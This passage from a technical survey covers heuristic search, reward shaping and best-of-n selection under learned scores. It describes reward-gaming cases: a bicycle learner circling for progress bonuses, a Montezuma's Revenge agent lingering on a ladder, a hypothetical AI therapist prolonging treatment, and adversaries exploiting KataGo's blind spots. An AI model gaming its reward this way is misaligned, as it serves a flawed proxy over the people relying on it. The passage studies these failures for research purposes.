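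Gestrin and Seipp tabulated the outcomes of all 720 tasks. With their best heuristic, the search ran out of time on 294 tasks and out of memory on 10. On another 48, the planner ran out of memory while translating the problem. This heuristic had no outcomes in the last category, which covers crashes and mistaken reports of a dead end. The table has no category for wrong plans because the search can't return one, though its plans may be longer than necessary.

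Two other projects from 2026 aim for shortest plans. In *LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning* (2026), a language model writes programs that choose which parts of a problem to keep in a simplified version. Exact costs in the simplified version can't exceed the real ones, so a bad choice gives a weak estimate but never an overestimate. The other project, the planner by Pereira and colleagues, uses heuristics that come with a machine-checked proof. With five minutes per task, it solved 348 of 1,170 tasks, while Scorpion, one of the strongest optimal planners, solved 272. A separate plan validator accepted every plan, and whenever several planners solved the same task, their plans had the same cost.

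Even so, more than two thirds of the tasks remained unsolved. Larger problems were especially hard. Of 595 competition tasks with more objects than any training task in their family, the new planner solved 53, Scorpion solved 13 and blind search solved none. The planner also rejected three tasks because they didn't meet the conditions of its proof. A planner can therefore fail to find an answer even when a proof of admissibility guarantees the quality of any answer it does find.

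### Searches that stop before the end

A chess program usually can't search to the end of the game, so it looks some number of moves ahead, scores the unfinished positions there, and works backwards from the scores. This procedure, called minimax, assumes that the program will choose the move with the highest score on its own turns and that the opponent will choose the move with the lowest. The program therefore picks its move using heuristic scores, and the winner under the rules of chess is known only later.

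Suppose a chess program looks six moves ahead and finds a line that wins a rook, but the opponent can force checkmate on the eighth move. The program scores the position after six moves highly, so it plays the first move of that line. A route planner that reached a dead end would go back and try another road. The chess program can detect the checkmate two moves later, when it comes within range, but by then it may be too late to avoid.

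*Research Re: search & Re-search* (2024) describes scoring an unfinished position as much harder than recognising a win, a loss or a draw. The usual remedy is to search further ahead. Zuckerman and colleagues write that in all popular games, programs that searched deeper almost always played better.

It is hard to explain in theory why deeper search usually improves decisions. In the early 1980s, Dana Nau and Donald Beal independently found games in which it makes them worse, an effect called game-tree pathology.

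Looking one move ahead can raise a program's error rate. Suppose a game has two possible moves in every position, and the program's evaluation confuses wins and losses 10% of the time. A position is lost for the player to move only if both moves lead to positions that the opponent wins. To recognise a lost position by looking one move ahead, the program has to evaluate both of the next positions correctly. If the errors are independent, the probability of this is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so the error rate for lost positions rises from 10% to 19%.

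For won positions, the error rate falls, because one winning move is enough. It falls to about 7% if the results of the two moves are independent and the share of lost positions is the same at every depth (about 38%). Under these assumptions, the average error rate over all positions is 11.7%, worse than the 10% without search, and it rises to 14.1% with two moves of lookahead and 16.0% with three. Minimax treats each score as exact, and picking the highest or lowest of several scores tends to select the mistaken ones.

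The assumption of independence does much of the damage. In real games, two positions that differ by one move tend to be about equally good. Take the extreme case in which both moves always lead to the same result and half of all positions are lost. The average error is then still 10% after one move, but it falls to 2.8% after two and to 0.3% after four, because the same mistake now has to happen several times over. (If both moves always lead to the same result, of course, it doesn't matter which one the program plays. Chess lies somewhere in between.)

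Researchers have found several other conditions under which the pathology goes away:

- The evaluation becomes accurate quickly enough as the game goes on. For one class of games, Judea Pearl showed that its error would have to fall by more than half with each additional move, which is a lot to ask.
- Some games end early. If wins and losses are scattered throughout the tree, the rules supply exact values for those positions.
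- The evaluation looks for forced wins. Abramson (1985), in *An Explanation of and Cure for Minimax Pathology*, tested an evaluation of this kind and found no pathology.
- The scores are real numbers rather than just "win" or "loss". According to *Pathology in Heuristic Search* (2008), a suitable model of the errors in such scores is enough to remove the effect.

Early endings and forced wins help much as a goal test does, by putting some exact results among the estimates. A search that reaches the end of the game on every line has only exact results, so it can't go wrong.

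Pathology can occur in Monte Carlo tree search as well as in minimax. Many newer programs use this method, which explores promising lines in more depth than others and averages the results. Researchers have constructed games with some of the properties of chess in which a common form of it makes worse decisions when it searches more. How much a deeper search helps therefore depends on the game and on how the evaluation's errors are distributed, and there is no general guarantee like the one for A*.

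### AlphaZero and KataGo

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned to beat the best existing programs in chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself. For each position, its neural network outputs a probability for each possible move and a value v between −1 and 1 that predicts the result of the game. A Monte Carlo tree search uses both to choose the next move. The search almost never reaches the end of the game, so AlphaZero, like any chess program, chooses its moves from estimates.

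The games themselves, however, do reach the end. The rules then give a result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and training adjusts the network to reduce the squared error (z − v)² for the positions in that game. If the network gave a position a value of 0.8 and the player went on to lose, the squared error is (−1 − 0.8)² = 3.24, and training pushes the value of similar positions down. An error can mislead the program in one game, but if it keeps leading to losses, training on those exact results pushes the network to correct it.

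This correction depends on games that end by themselves. McAleer, Agostinelli and colleagues point out in *Solving the Rubik's Cube with Approximate Policy Iteration* that a game of Go, chess or shogi always ends with a reward, while the cube has only one solved state. Random turns almost never reach that state, so a learner that started from scrambled cubes would get almost no exact results. DeepCubeA got round this by scrambling the solved cube to make its training examples. Some of these were only a few turns from the goal, and it could learn correct distances for those first.

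Exact results can correct only the errors that show up in the games. If two copies of a program misjudge the same type of position, they may never steer towards it, or they may reach it and fail to exploit each other's mistakes because they share the misjudgement. KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, also learned mainly from games against itself and had such a weakness. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes how researchers trained opponents specifically to beat it. These adversaries won more than 97% of their games against KataGo by leading it into positions where it made serious blunders, although amateur players beat them easily.

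In the best-known attack, the adversary lets KataGo build a closed ring of stones around some of the adversary's own, then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo's network rates the ring as safe until shortly before the adversary captures it, and a moderate amount of extra search doesn't reveal the danger in time. KataGo was far stronger than any human by ordinary standards, and the exact results of millions of games had shaped its estimates, but hardly any of those games contained a position like this.

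Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defenses in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They examined a version of KataGo that had trained on hand-built examples of the attack, repeatedly trained the program against new adversaries, and tried a different type of network. Some of these defenses stopped known attacks, but newly trained adversaries still beat all three versions, mostly with variations on the same ring.

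The rules of Go gave the correct result in every one of these games, however high KataGo's own estimate had been a few moves before it lost. A planner applies its goal test before anyone carries out the plan, so a bad candidate wastes only computing time. KataGo, however, gets its exact result only when the game ends. In training, that is soon enough, because a lost practice game does little harm and the next version of the network can learn from it. In a match, each move is final, so the result comes too late for KataGo to choose a better one.

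## Value estimates written into the reward

KataGo lost those games because its estimates were wrong. Even an accurate estimate can make a system fail if designers write it into the reward, because the system may then get more reward by collecting the estimate repeatedly than by reaching the goal.

### Rewards that mislead a short search

Anderson, Stephenson and colleagues (2018), in *Deceptive Games*, built small video games in which quick rewards lead to a low final score. They remarked that a deceptive reward is an inadmissible heuristic if one thinks of reward as an estimate of the distance to the best strategy. In SisterSaviour, for example, killing a hostage earns 2 points and rescuing one earns only 1. But rescuing all three hostages gives the player the power to defeat the enemy guarding them, and defeating it earns another 14 points. A player who kills the hostages cannot defeat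 the enemy and loses the game.

The researchers ran 36 game-playing programs ten times on each level. Only 14 of the 360 runs of SisterSaviour reached the score that required rescuing the hostages. In the first level of DeceptiCoins, the player chooses between a path with a few coins close by and a path with more coins further on. A wall then closes behind the player. The programs took the richer path in 116 of 360 runs. No program succeeded on every game, and a program's overall rank was a weak predictor of its results on any single game. A simple greedy search finished 33rd overall but reached the target score in nine of ten runs of a game about catching butterflies, while the top-ranked program did so in two.

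The comparison with an inadmissible heuristic is accurate about the direction of the error. A program that looks only a few moves ahead undervalues the path with more coins, which is like overestimating the remaining cost in A*. It then takes the path with fewer coins, much as A* returned S-A-G when the estimate for B was too high.

But the reward in these games contains no error. The total score defines success, and Anderson and colleagues note that nobody could deceive a player with unlimited computing power, since an exhaustive search would find the best strategy. The programs went wrong because they judged the total from its first few points. Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019) point out in *“Superstition” in the Network* that the competition framework gives a planner only 40 milliseconds per move, which left the programs little choice. More search would have helped them, but if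 a learned reward is mistaken, an exhaustive search finds whatever that reward scores highest.

Bontrager and colleagues also trained a reinforcement learner on some of the games. In Flower, a seed is worth nothing at first and grows into a flower worth 10 points. The learner's score rose while it learned where the flowers were, then fell once it became so quick that it picked the seeds before they could grow. It ended with an average of 229 points, against 605 for a planner based on A*. The researchers could see the decline because the training curve showed the true score. If the learner had been trained on a faulty substitute for the score, a curve showing that substitute could have kept rising.

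The level WaferThinMints fits this account less neatly. Each of the first nine mints earns a point and the tenth kills the player. The programs stopped at nine in 235 of 360 runs. When the designers added an exit that wins the game at once, only 48 runs collected all nine points, because most programs left early. Whether that was a mistake depends on whether success means winning or scoring, and the designers had to decide which.

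### A bonus for progress

A well-known case of guidance that changed the goal involved a simulated bicycle that had to stay upright and reach a target. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) first rewarded the learner for driving towards the target and did not penalise it for driving away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, earning the reward whenever it approached the target and riding back without a penalty.

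The bonus was accurate, since the bicycle earned it only when it was getting closer to the target. The problem came from adding up the bonuses as reward. A search algorithm could have safely used the same information to decide which states to expand first.

Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) simplify the problem to a bicycle moving along a few positions in a row. Every move loses 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal, so a move forward now earns 2 points and a move back still loses 1. The bicycle therefore gains 1 point each time it goes forward and back. Without a time limit or discounting, it can repeat this until it has collected more points than it could by finishing.

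If the designer also deducts 3 points for each move away from the goal, a move back loses 4 points and a round trip loses 2, the same as before the bonus was added.

### Paying for differences

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a theorem. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following bonus to the reward for each step from s to s′:

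F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number of at most 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. The same policies (rules for choosing actions) are optimal with or without the added reward, whatever potential the designer chooses. Adding rewards to speed up learning is called reward shaping, and this form of it is called potential-based shaping.

The reason is visible when one adds up the bonuses along a path s₀, s₁, …, s_T with their discounts:

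[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γ^T Φ(s_T) − γ^(T−1) Φ(s_(T−1))] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel. If the potential is 0 wherever a run can end, only −Φ(s₀) is left. The system receives this amount whichever path it takes, so the bonus can't make one path better than another.

A heuristic can therefore serve as the potential if its sign is reversed, because it measures cost, so Φ(s) = −h(s). In the small graph that A* searched earlier, h was 1 at S, 3 at A, 2 at B and 0 at G. Without discounting, the bonuses are −2 and 3 on the path S-A-G, and −1 and 2 on S-B-G. Both pairs add up to 1, so the total reward for S-B-G remains one point higher. If the estimate for B rises to 6, the bonuses on S-B-G become −5 and 6, which still add up to 1. This overestimate made A* return the longer path, but it doesn't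 change which path has the highest shaped reward.

Ng and colleagues also proved the converse: a designer who knows nothing about how the environment works can't rely on any other form of bonus, because it will make a worse policy optimal in some environment. The rewards that language models wrote in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) don't have the required form, so they lack the guarantee. Bonuses that the system can earn at every step are especially risky, because they can make it worthwhile to delay finishing. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which trains language models to navigate websites, gives up the exact guarantee in return for more frequent feedback.

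### What the guarantee leaves open

The theorem concerns the best policy, not how quickly a system learns it. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner that uses the potential as its initial value estimate. The potential therefore works like a heuristic, in that a good initial estimate saves time and experience has to correct a bad one.

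In *Reinforcement Learning for Classical Planning*, Gehring, Asai and colleagues (2021) used standard planning heuristics as potentials, so their network only had to learn a correction to the heuristic. The network needed less experience than one that received no guidance until it reached the goal. After training on Blocksworld problems with two to six objects, it improved the search on problems with up to 50 objects.

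Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, compared several bonuses in 160 training runs, using preregistered tests. In one task, a learner that sees only the squares around it has to cross a small grid through the single gap in a line of lava. It learned faster with the length of the shortest open path as the heuristic than with no shaping. Straight-line distance, which ignores the lava, gave no detectable benefit. They also tried a bonus that rewarded progress without penalizing retreat, as in the bicycle experiment. None of the 20 runs with this bonus learned the task. They calculated that stepping back and forth between two squares forever could yield about 2.0 in discounted bonus, roughly as much as reaching the goal.

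Shaping can also make behaviour worse during training. With straight-line distance as the potential, the learner died in the lava more than twice as often early on. The potential is −0.5 halfway to the goal, but it has to be 0 wherever a run ends, including in the lava. A step into the lava from there therefore earns a bonus of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. The bonuses add up to the same amount over a whole run either way, so dying is never the best policy, but early in training the learner encounters the large immediate bonus first. These extra deaths matter a good deal for a robot that learns in the real world.

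### A three-state example

A designer who adds a progress bonus at least knows that it is there. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study what happens when part of the value function gets into the reward without anyone intending it. They write r for the true reward, V* for the value function of the best policy, and r̂ for the reward that the system actually maximises. In their definition, r̂ conflates reward and value if there are numbers c > 0, k and β, with β above 0 and at most 1, such that

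c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)·r + β·V*

The constants c and k change only the scale and the zero point, so they don't affect how policies rank. The number β is the degree of conflation. At β = 0.1, the system maximises a mixture of nine parts reward and one part value.

Their example has three states and two actions, move and stay. The common state has a reward of 0, and each attempt to move from it succeeds only with a small probability ε. A successful move leads to an intermediate state with a reward of −1, where the system can stay indefinitely. Moving again leads to the goal, which has a large reward M. After one step at the goal, either action returns the system to the common state. The designer wants the highest average reward per step.

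With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, a system that always moves spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, one in the intermediate state and one at the goal. It earns 20 − 1 = 19 points every 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step, and no policy does better. The worst policy goes to the intermediate state and stays there, for an average of −1 per step.

| State | True reward | Value, with the common state set to 0 | Reward at β = 0.1 |
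|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Intermediate | −1 | 18.6 | 1.0 |
| Goal | 20 | 19.8 | 20.0 |

The intermediate state has a reward of −1, but it is almost as valuable as the goal because the goal can be reached from it with certainty in one step. Mixing in a tenth of the value raises its reward to about 1 and leaves the other two rewards almost unchanged. The intended policy now earns 21 points every 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 1 per step. A system that maximises this reward will therefore stay there permanently. Its score will be almost five times that of the intended policy, but its true average reward will be −1 per step.

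Staying already becomes the best policy once the reward for the intermediate state exceeds about 0.2, which with these numbers happens at a β of about 0.06. By Theorem 1 of the paper, however small β is, every policy that maximises the conflated reward has a true average of −1 if M is large enough and ε small enough. In an extended version of the paper, Marklund and colleagues prove this for M above 9/β² and ε below β/3. For β = 0.1, the proof requires M above 900, much more than this example needs.

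The same values do no harm if they enter as a potential. Suppose the designer adds V*(s′) − V*(s) to the true reward, with no discounting. A system that stays in the intermediate state gets no bonus, because its value hasn't changed, so it still earns −1 per step. Moving on from there earns −1 + 19.8 − 18.6, or about 0.19 with unrounded values. Moving earns the same 0.19 on average in the other two states. With this potential, a system that looks only one step ahead would choose correctly everywhere. The difference rewards the system only for getting closer to the goal, whereas adding V* itself rewards it for being close, again at every step it remains there.

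### How value gets into a learned reward

The standard way of training reward models on people's choices can conflate reward with value. The training formula assumes that a viewer comparing two clips adds up the rewards within each, but people also think about what will happen next. A viewer may well prefer a clip in which a robot has just got into position to grasp a cup but hasn't grasped it yet.

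Marklund and colleagues model such a viewer as adding the value of the clip's last state to the rewards before it. Suppose both clips are a single step from the same state, one to state a and the other to state b. The starting reward is the same for both and cancels out, so the choice depends only on V*(a) − V*(b). The training formula models the choice as depending on r̂(a) − r̂(b). With unlimited data, and comparisons that link all the states, the reward that fits best is therefore V* plus a constant (their Theorem 2). This is complete conflation, with β = 1. In the three-state example with ε = 0.01, the learned reward makes staying in the intermediate state the best policy whenever M is larger than about 1.01.

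Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value rather than pure value. The result also depends on the model of the viewer, and real people surely foresee the future less accurately than a viewer who knew V* would. Still, the error doesn't come from careless answers, and collecting more of the same data wouldn't remove it. Unlike random errors in a learned reward, it systematically raises the score of states that lead to something good.

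Rewarding a related quantity, the advantage of an action, would be safer in principle. The advantage is how much worse an action is than the best one available, so it is 0 for the best action and negative for the others. Knox and colleagues, cited by Marklund and colleagues, showed that a system rewarded with the exact advantage still has the right optimal policy. Waiting near the goal earns nothing extra under such a reward. But when Knox and colleagues used a learned approximation, the trained systems did poorly in several test environments.

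### Where conflation does serious damage

According to Marklund and colleagues, two properties make an environment sensitive to conflation. Such an environment has high-reward states that the system can't visit often, and high-value states that it can visit often but whose true reward is well below average. In the three-state example, the long wait in the common state provides the first property and the option to stay in the intermediate state provides the second.

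Many tasks with a definite end have the first property in an extreme form, because finishing the task stops all further reward. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained a system on this game with a reward learned from human feedback, and the system stayed on the top rung of the ladder. Marklund and colleagues interpret this as conflation, because the learned reward was high while the system climbed, although the game gave no reward for climbing. They exclude a similar case from another game, in which the system kept moving back and forth under a window instead of catching the suspect behind it. The learned reward in that case probably also rewarded near misses, which is a different error.

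Their hypothetical example is an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Treatment often starts by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then builds up to longer periods. If the learned reward is given for each short success, and a cured patient stops coming, the AI gets the most reward by asking for one-minute exercises indefinitely. A provider would probably notice and correct this, but the system might then settle on some other intermediate step.

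Theorem 1 applies only to the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues leave a more general theorem to future work. They also expect few real learned rewards to fit their definition exactly. The damage depends on a system being able to stay where it is and collect the same reward again. A system has little chance to do this when a reward model scores a finished summary once, so the danger is greater for systems that act over many steps and are scored along the way.

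### Heuristics that fade out

Paying a system for a state's estimated value can still be useful if the designer changes the rest of the objective to match. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, add part of a heuristic to the reward for each step and at the same time make the system more short-sighted. In their work, h(s) estimates the future reward from s, so higher is better. With a mixing coefficient λ between 0 and 1, the system maximises

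r + (1 − λ)·γ·h(s′), with discount factor λγ instead of γ

At λ = 1, this is the original problem. At λ = 0, the system looks only one step ahead and relies on the heuristic for everything after that. For values in between, the heuristic stands in for the part of the future that the lower discount factor cuts off.

The lower discount factor also limits what the system can gain by staying in one state. Take γ = 0.99 and a state with a positive estimate h. If the system earned h at every step forever, the discounted total would be 100h. With λ = 0.95, each step pays 0.0495h and later steps count for much less, so the total is about 0.83h. Waiting in a promising state can therefore never earn more than h from the heuristic.

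A bad heuristic can still change the best policy while λ is below 1. Cheng and colleagues show this with a row of ten positions, where a misleading heuristic at λ = 0.5 makes the system choose wrong moves. Their method therefore raises λ during training, which gradually removes the heuristic from the objective. They split the remaining loss into a bias, which comes from solving the altered problem, and a regret, which comes from solving it imperfectly. A smaller λ makes the problem easier to learn but allows more bias.

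In five simulated robot tasks, with 30 runs each, the method generally learned faster than the same algorithm without a heuristic, though in one task it may have settled on a worse solution. Potential-based shaping did worse than the unmodified reward. Cheng and colleagues say this is because shaping changes the scale of the rewards, to which the learning algorithm is sensitive, and leaves the system with the same long-range problem to solve. In one task, the best setting kept λ close to 0.95 throughout, so the heuristic never fully faded out, and the researchers accepted a possible bias in exchange for faster learning.

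### Shaped and sparse rewards in planning

Designers who have an accurate goal test can reward only the result, which avoids the risk of changing the goal. Such a reward is called sparse because the system gets no feedback until the end. In *Understanding Reward Shaping in Planning*, Shuhailo, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026) measured how much this reduces performance on nine families of problems from the 2023 planning competition. They trained the same network with the same algorithm under nine training signals and counted the problems it solved, averaging over three runs.

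Potential-based shaping with a planning heuristic solved 41.6% of the problems, while a reward given only at the end, equal to the number of subgoals achieved by then, solved 40.4%. Shaping helped in Blocksworld (70.2% against 62.9%) but hurt slightly in several other problem families, and it often led to much longer plans. Shuhailo and colleagues conclude that the common forms of shaping don't consistently beat sparse rewards, but they limit this conclusion to their own setting, which used one learning algorithm and allowed 30 seconds per attempt.

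Another of their rewards was positive for each increase in the number of subgoals achieved and negative for each decrease. The success rate with this reward was 39.5%, close to the rate with the reward given at the end. This is unsurprising because, without discounting, the changes telescope to the final number of subgoals achieved minus the initial number, so both rewards rank the plans for a given problem in the same way.

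Rewarding relative improvement worked much worse, at 28.1%. Going from one achieved subgoal to two earns 1 point, because the number has doubled, while going back to one loses only half a point. A system that keeps undoing and redoing the same subgoal therefore gains half a point per round, just as the bicycle gained by circling. Shuhailo and colleagues didn't test whether such loops caused the poor result. In Transport, where vehicles deliver packages, the system solved 29.3% of the problems when rewarded for relative improvement and 71.4% when rewarded at the end.

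## What happens to errors when the learned score picks the answer

A learned score can mislead a system even if nobody has mixed value estimates into it. For any output,

score = true value + error

so an output can come top because it is good or because the evaluator overrates it. Picking the highest score therefore favours outputs with positive errors, even if the errors average zero over all outputs.

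### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts described this problem long before anyone trained reward models. If a company estimates the value of several projects and picks the one with the highest estimate, that project will, on average, be worth less than its estimate. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect, and *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) works through its examples. Suppose three projects are all worth 0, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. With ten projects, the highest averages 1.54.

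Ben-Haim also gives a short proof that covers much more than this example. Let w be the candidate with the highest score and b the one with the highest true value. Then

score(w) − value(w) ≥ score(w) − value(b) ≥ score(b) − value(b)

The first step holds because b has the highest value, and the second because w has the highest score. The left side is the winner's error and the right side is b's error. The true values alone determine which candidate is b, so if every candidate's error averages 0, b's error does too. The winner's error therefore averages at least 0. The proof doesn't require the errors to be normally distributed or independent of one another.

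The curse weakens when the candidates clearly differ. If the three projects are worth −1, 0 and 1, the company picks the best one 73% of the time and overestimates its choice by 0.54 on average. (The original paper gave this figure as 0.22 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007.) If the projects are worth −3, 0 and 3, the overestimate is only 0.07.

Errors that the candidates share also do less damage. If an oil company overestimates the amount of oil in a field, it overrates every plan for developing the field, but the ranking of the plans may not change. Likewise, in best-of-n, a reward model that scores every answer to a prompt too high by the same amount still picks the right one.

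### How much of the gain is real

Suppose that best-of-n picks the highest-scoring of 100 outputs, and that each score is the sum of a true value and an error, which are independent and normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 normal draws is on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score averages about 3.55. Value and error have the same distribution, so on average each makes up half of any score. The winner's true value therefore averages about 1.77, and the other 1.77 is error.

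| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's true value | True value with perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

More search increases the true value at every step here, although half of the apparent gain is error. Going from 10 to 100 candidates adds 0.69 to the true value, while going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds only 0.43. The gains would shrink like this even with perfect selection, because the expected maximum of n standard normal draws grows only about as fast as √(2 ln n), a classical result that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses in its analysis of best-of-n.

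With other standard deviations, the share of the winner's score that is real equals the variance of the values divided by the variance of the scores. If the values have a standard deviation of 1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 2, this share is 1/(1 + 4), or one fifth. The winner of 100 candidates then scores 5.61 and is worth 1.12. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives the same split for systems that propose changes to themselves and notes that it matches an equation animal breeders use to predict how much of a selected trait the next generation will inherit.

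That paper also considers a rule that accepts any change whose measured gain is positive. Suppose a change makes the system worse by an amount e, and the measurement has normal noise with standard deviation e. The change passes about 16% of the time. When it does, the measured gain averages about 0.53e, though the true effect is −e.

### One bad output in a thousand

Now suppose that one output in 1,000 is bad but gets a higher score than every sound output. It might contain a phrase that the reward model greatly overrates, for example. Best-of-n returns a sound output only if all n candidates are sound, so it returns a bad one with probability

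1 − 0.999^n

To see the effect on quality, let the sound outputs follow the normal case above and let each bad output be worth −5.

| Candidates | Chance of a bad answer | Average true value | Average true value with an exact test | Average number of checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.03 | 1.09 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.13 | 1.77 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −2.32 | 2.29 | 2 |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | −5.00 | 2.72 | 11 |

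Without a test, the average true value of the chosen output peaks at about 1.27 with 40 to 50 candidates and then collapses, while its average score keeps rising. An exact test for bad outputs removes this problem. The program goes down the ranking and returns the first output that passes. With 10,000 candidates, about ten bad outputs come first, so it needs only about 11 checks.

A benchmark could easily miss this flaw. If it tests whether the reward model can pick the better of two randomly drawn outputs, only about 0.2% of the pairs contain a bad output. Best-of-n, however, selects mostly from the top of the score distribution. With 64 candidates, the winner comes from the top 1% of outputs by score about half the time.

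Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Whether or Where?*. Suppose two reward models have the same relationship between score rank and true value, except among the top fraction δ of outputs. Then the average true values of their best-of-n winners differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^n times the full range of possible values. The example above has the same form, with δ = 0.001. A flaw in the top 0.1% has little effect until n approaches 1,000, so a trial with 100 candidates can't show that 10,000 would be safe.

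### Light and heavy tails

Whether more search helps in the long run depends largely on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) call an error heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. Normally distributed errors are light-tailed. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target.

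When a system keeps only outputs that score above a threshold, raising the threshold can have opposite effects on their average value, depending on how errors and values are distributed. If large errors become rarer faster than any exponential, and value has no upper limit, the average grows without limit as the threshold rises. If the errors have heavy tails, and the tail of the values is sufficiently lighter, the average falls back to that of a random output. Both results assume that errors are independent of value.

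An output can score 10 by having a value of 5 and an error of 5, or a value of 0 and an error of 10. If value and error both follow a standard normal distribution, the first combination is about 70 billion times as likely as the second, because two rather rare events together are far more likely than one extremely rare one. A very high score is therefore good evidence of high value. If value is still normal but the density of large errors falls as 1/x⁴, doubling an error makes it only 16 times rarer, and the second combination is about 17,000 times as likely as the first. A very high score is then evidence of a large error and provides almost no information about value.

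Gui and colleagues add a case between these two, in which values have an upper limit and errors have exponential tails. The winner's value then levels off somewhere between the average and the maximum. Suppose that half of all answers are correct, with value 1, the rest are incorrect, with value 0, and each extra point of error makes an error e ≈ 2.7 times rarer. An answer with a given score is then at most 2.7 times as likely to be correct as incorrect, no matter how high the score, so best-of-n can't get beyond about 73% correct.

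The effect of heavy tails may not appear until there are many candidates. In simulations by Gui and colleagues with up to 512 candidates, the average value clearly began to fall for the heaviest tails they tried. For the lightest of their heavy-tailed distributions, it was still rising at 512, although they prove that it must eventually return to the average.

When a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed and independent of an output's true value, strong selection does no better or worse than picking an output at random. In the one-in-a-thousand example, selection does far worse than a random pick because the outputs the reward model overrates are the bad ones.

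Kwa and colleagues also looked at the tails of actual reward models. They had a language model write 16,000 short texts and scored them with the reward model Starling 7B. The scores were roughly normal, which suggests light-tailed errors but doesn't prove it, since the sample may miss the extreme tail. Their theorem implies that quality should keep rising if errors are light-tailed and independent, but earlier experiments had found that it eventually fell. They attribute the fall to errors that, in practice, depend on value.

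### When worse outputs have larger errors

An evaluator can be right on average at every level of value and still mislead a search if it is less reliable at some levels than at others. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which values are normal with a standard deviation of 1. Outputs worth between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all others have no error. A score above 6 then almost always belongs to a middling output, because an error of 5 or 6 is far more common than a value of 6. As the threshold rises, the average value tends to 1 instead of growing without limit. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but within the middling range a high score still favours the better outputs, which pushes the average to the top of that range.)

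Gui and colleagues prove that when true values are bounded and the score's errors are normally distributed, very strong selection ends up choosing outputs from the level of true value where the errors vary most. If that level is below average, the result is worse than a random pick. In their simulations of this case, the average true value began to fall as selection strengthened in four of six settings. In one of those four, the score still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

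Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat tasks whose answers are simply right or wrong. Best-of-n succeeds if the highest-scoring right answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose that the scores of right answers are normal with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers are normal with mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, best-of-n first improves and then gets worse. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

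n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

n* is very sensitive to the spread of the scores. If right answers score 1 point higher than wrong ones on average, with a standard deviation of 1, n* is about 7 when the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.5 and about 3,000 when it is 1.25. The formula gives only a rough scale for the number of candidates at which accuracy peaks.

Even when an imperfect score's failure rate approaches zero as candidates are added, it falls more slowly than an exact test's. If each answer is right with probability p, an exact test fails only when all n candidates are wrong. The probability of this is (1 − p)^n, which falls exponentially with n. Yano and colleagues find that with normally distributed scores, the failure rate falls only roughly as a power of n.

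Dependence between value and error is not always harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies values and errors that are jointly normal but correlated. True value still rises in proportion to the score threshold if values vary more than errors. If errors vary more and are strongly negatively correlated with value, value can fall as the score rises. With a standard deviation of 2 for errors, 1 for values and a correlation of −0.6, the highest-scoring of 100 candidates has a true value of about −0.31 on average. But such a score is already slightly negatively correlated with value among ordinary outputs, so a modest sample of labelled outputs could reveal the problem.

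In their second example, the formula for ordinary outputs contains no such warning. They construct heavy-tailed errors that tend to be largest for the least valuable outputs. As the score threshold rises, the average value falls towards 0, the lowest possible value. They also find it falls faster if the errors have a somewhat lighter tail, so heavier tails aren't always worse when errors depend on value.

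### A limit on the largest error

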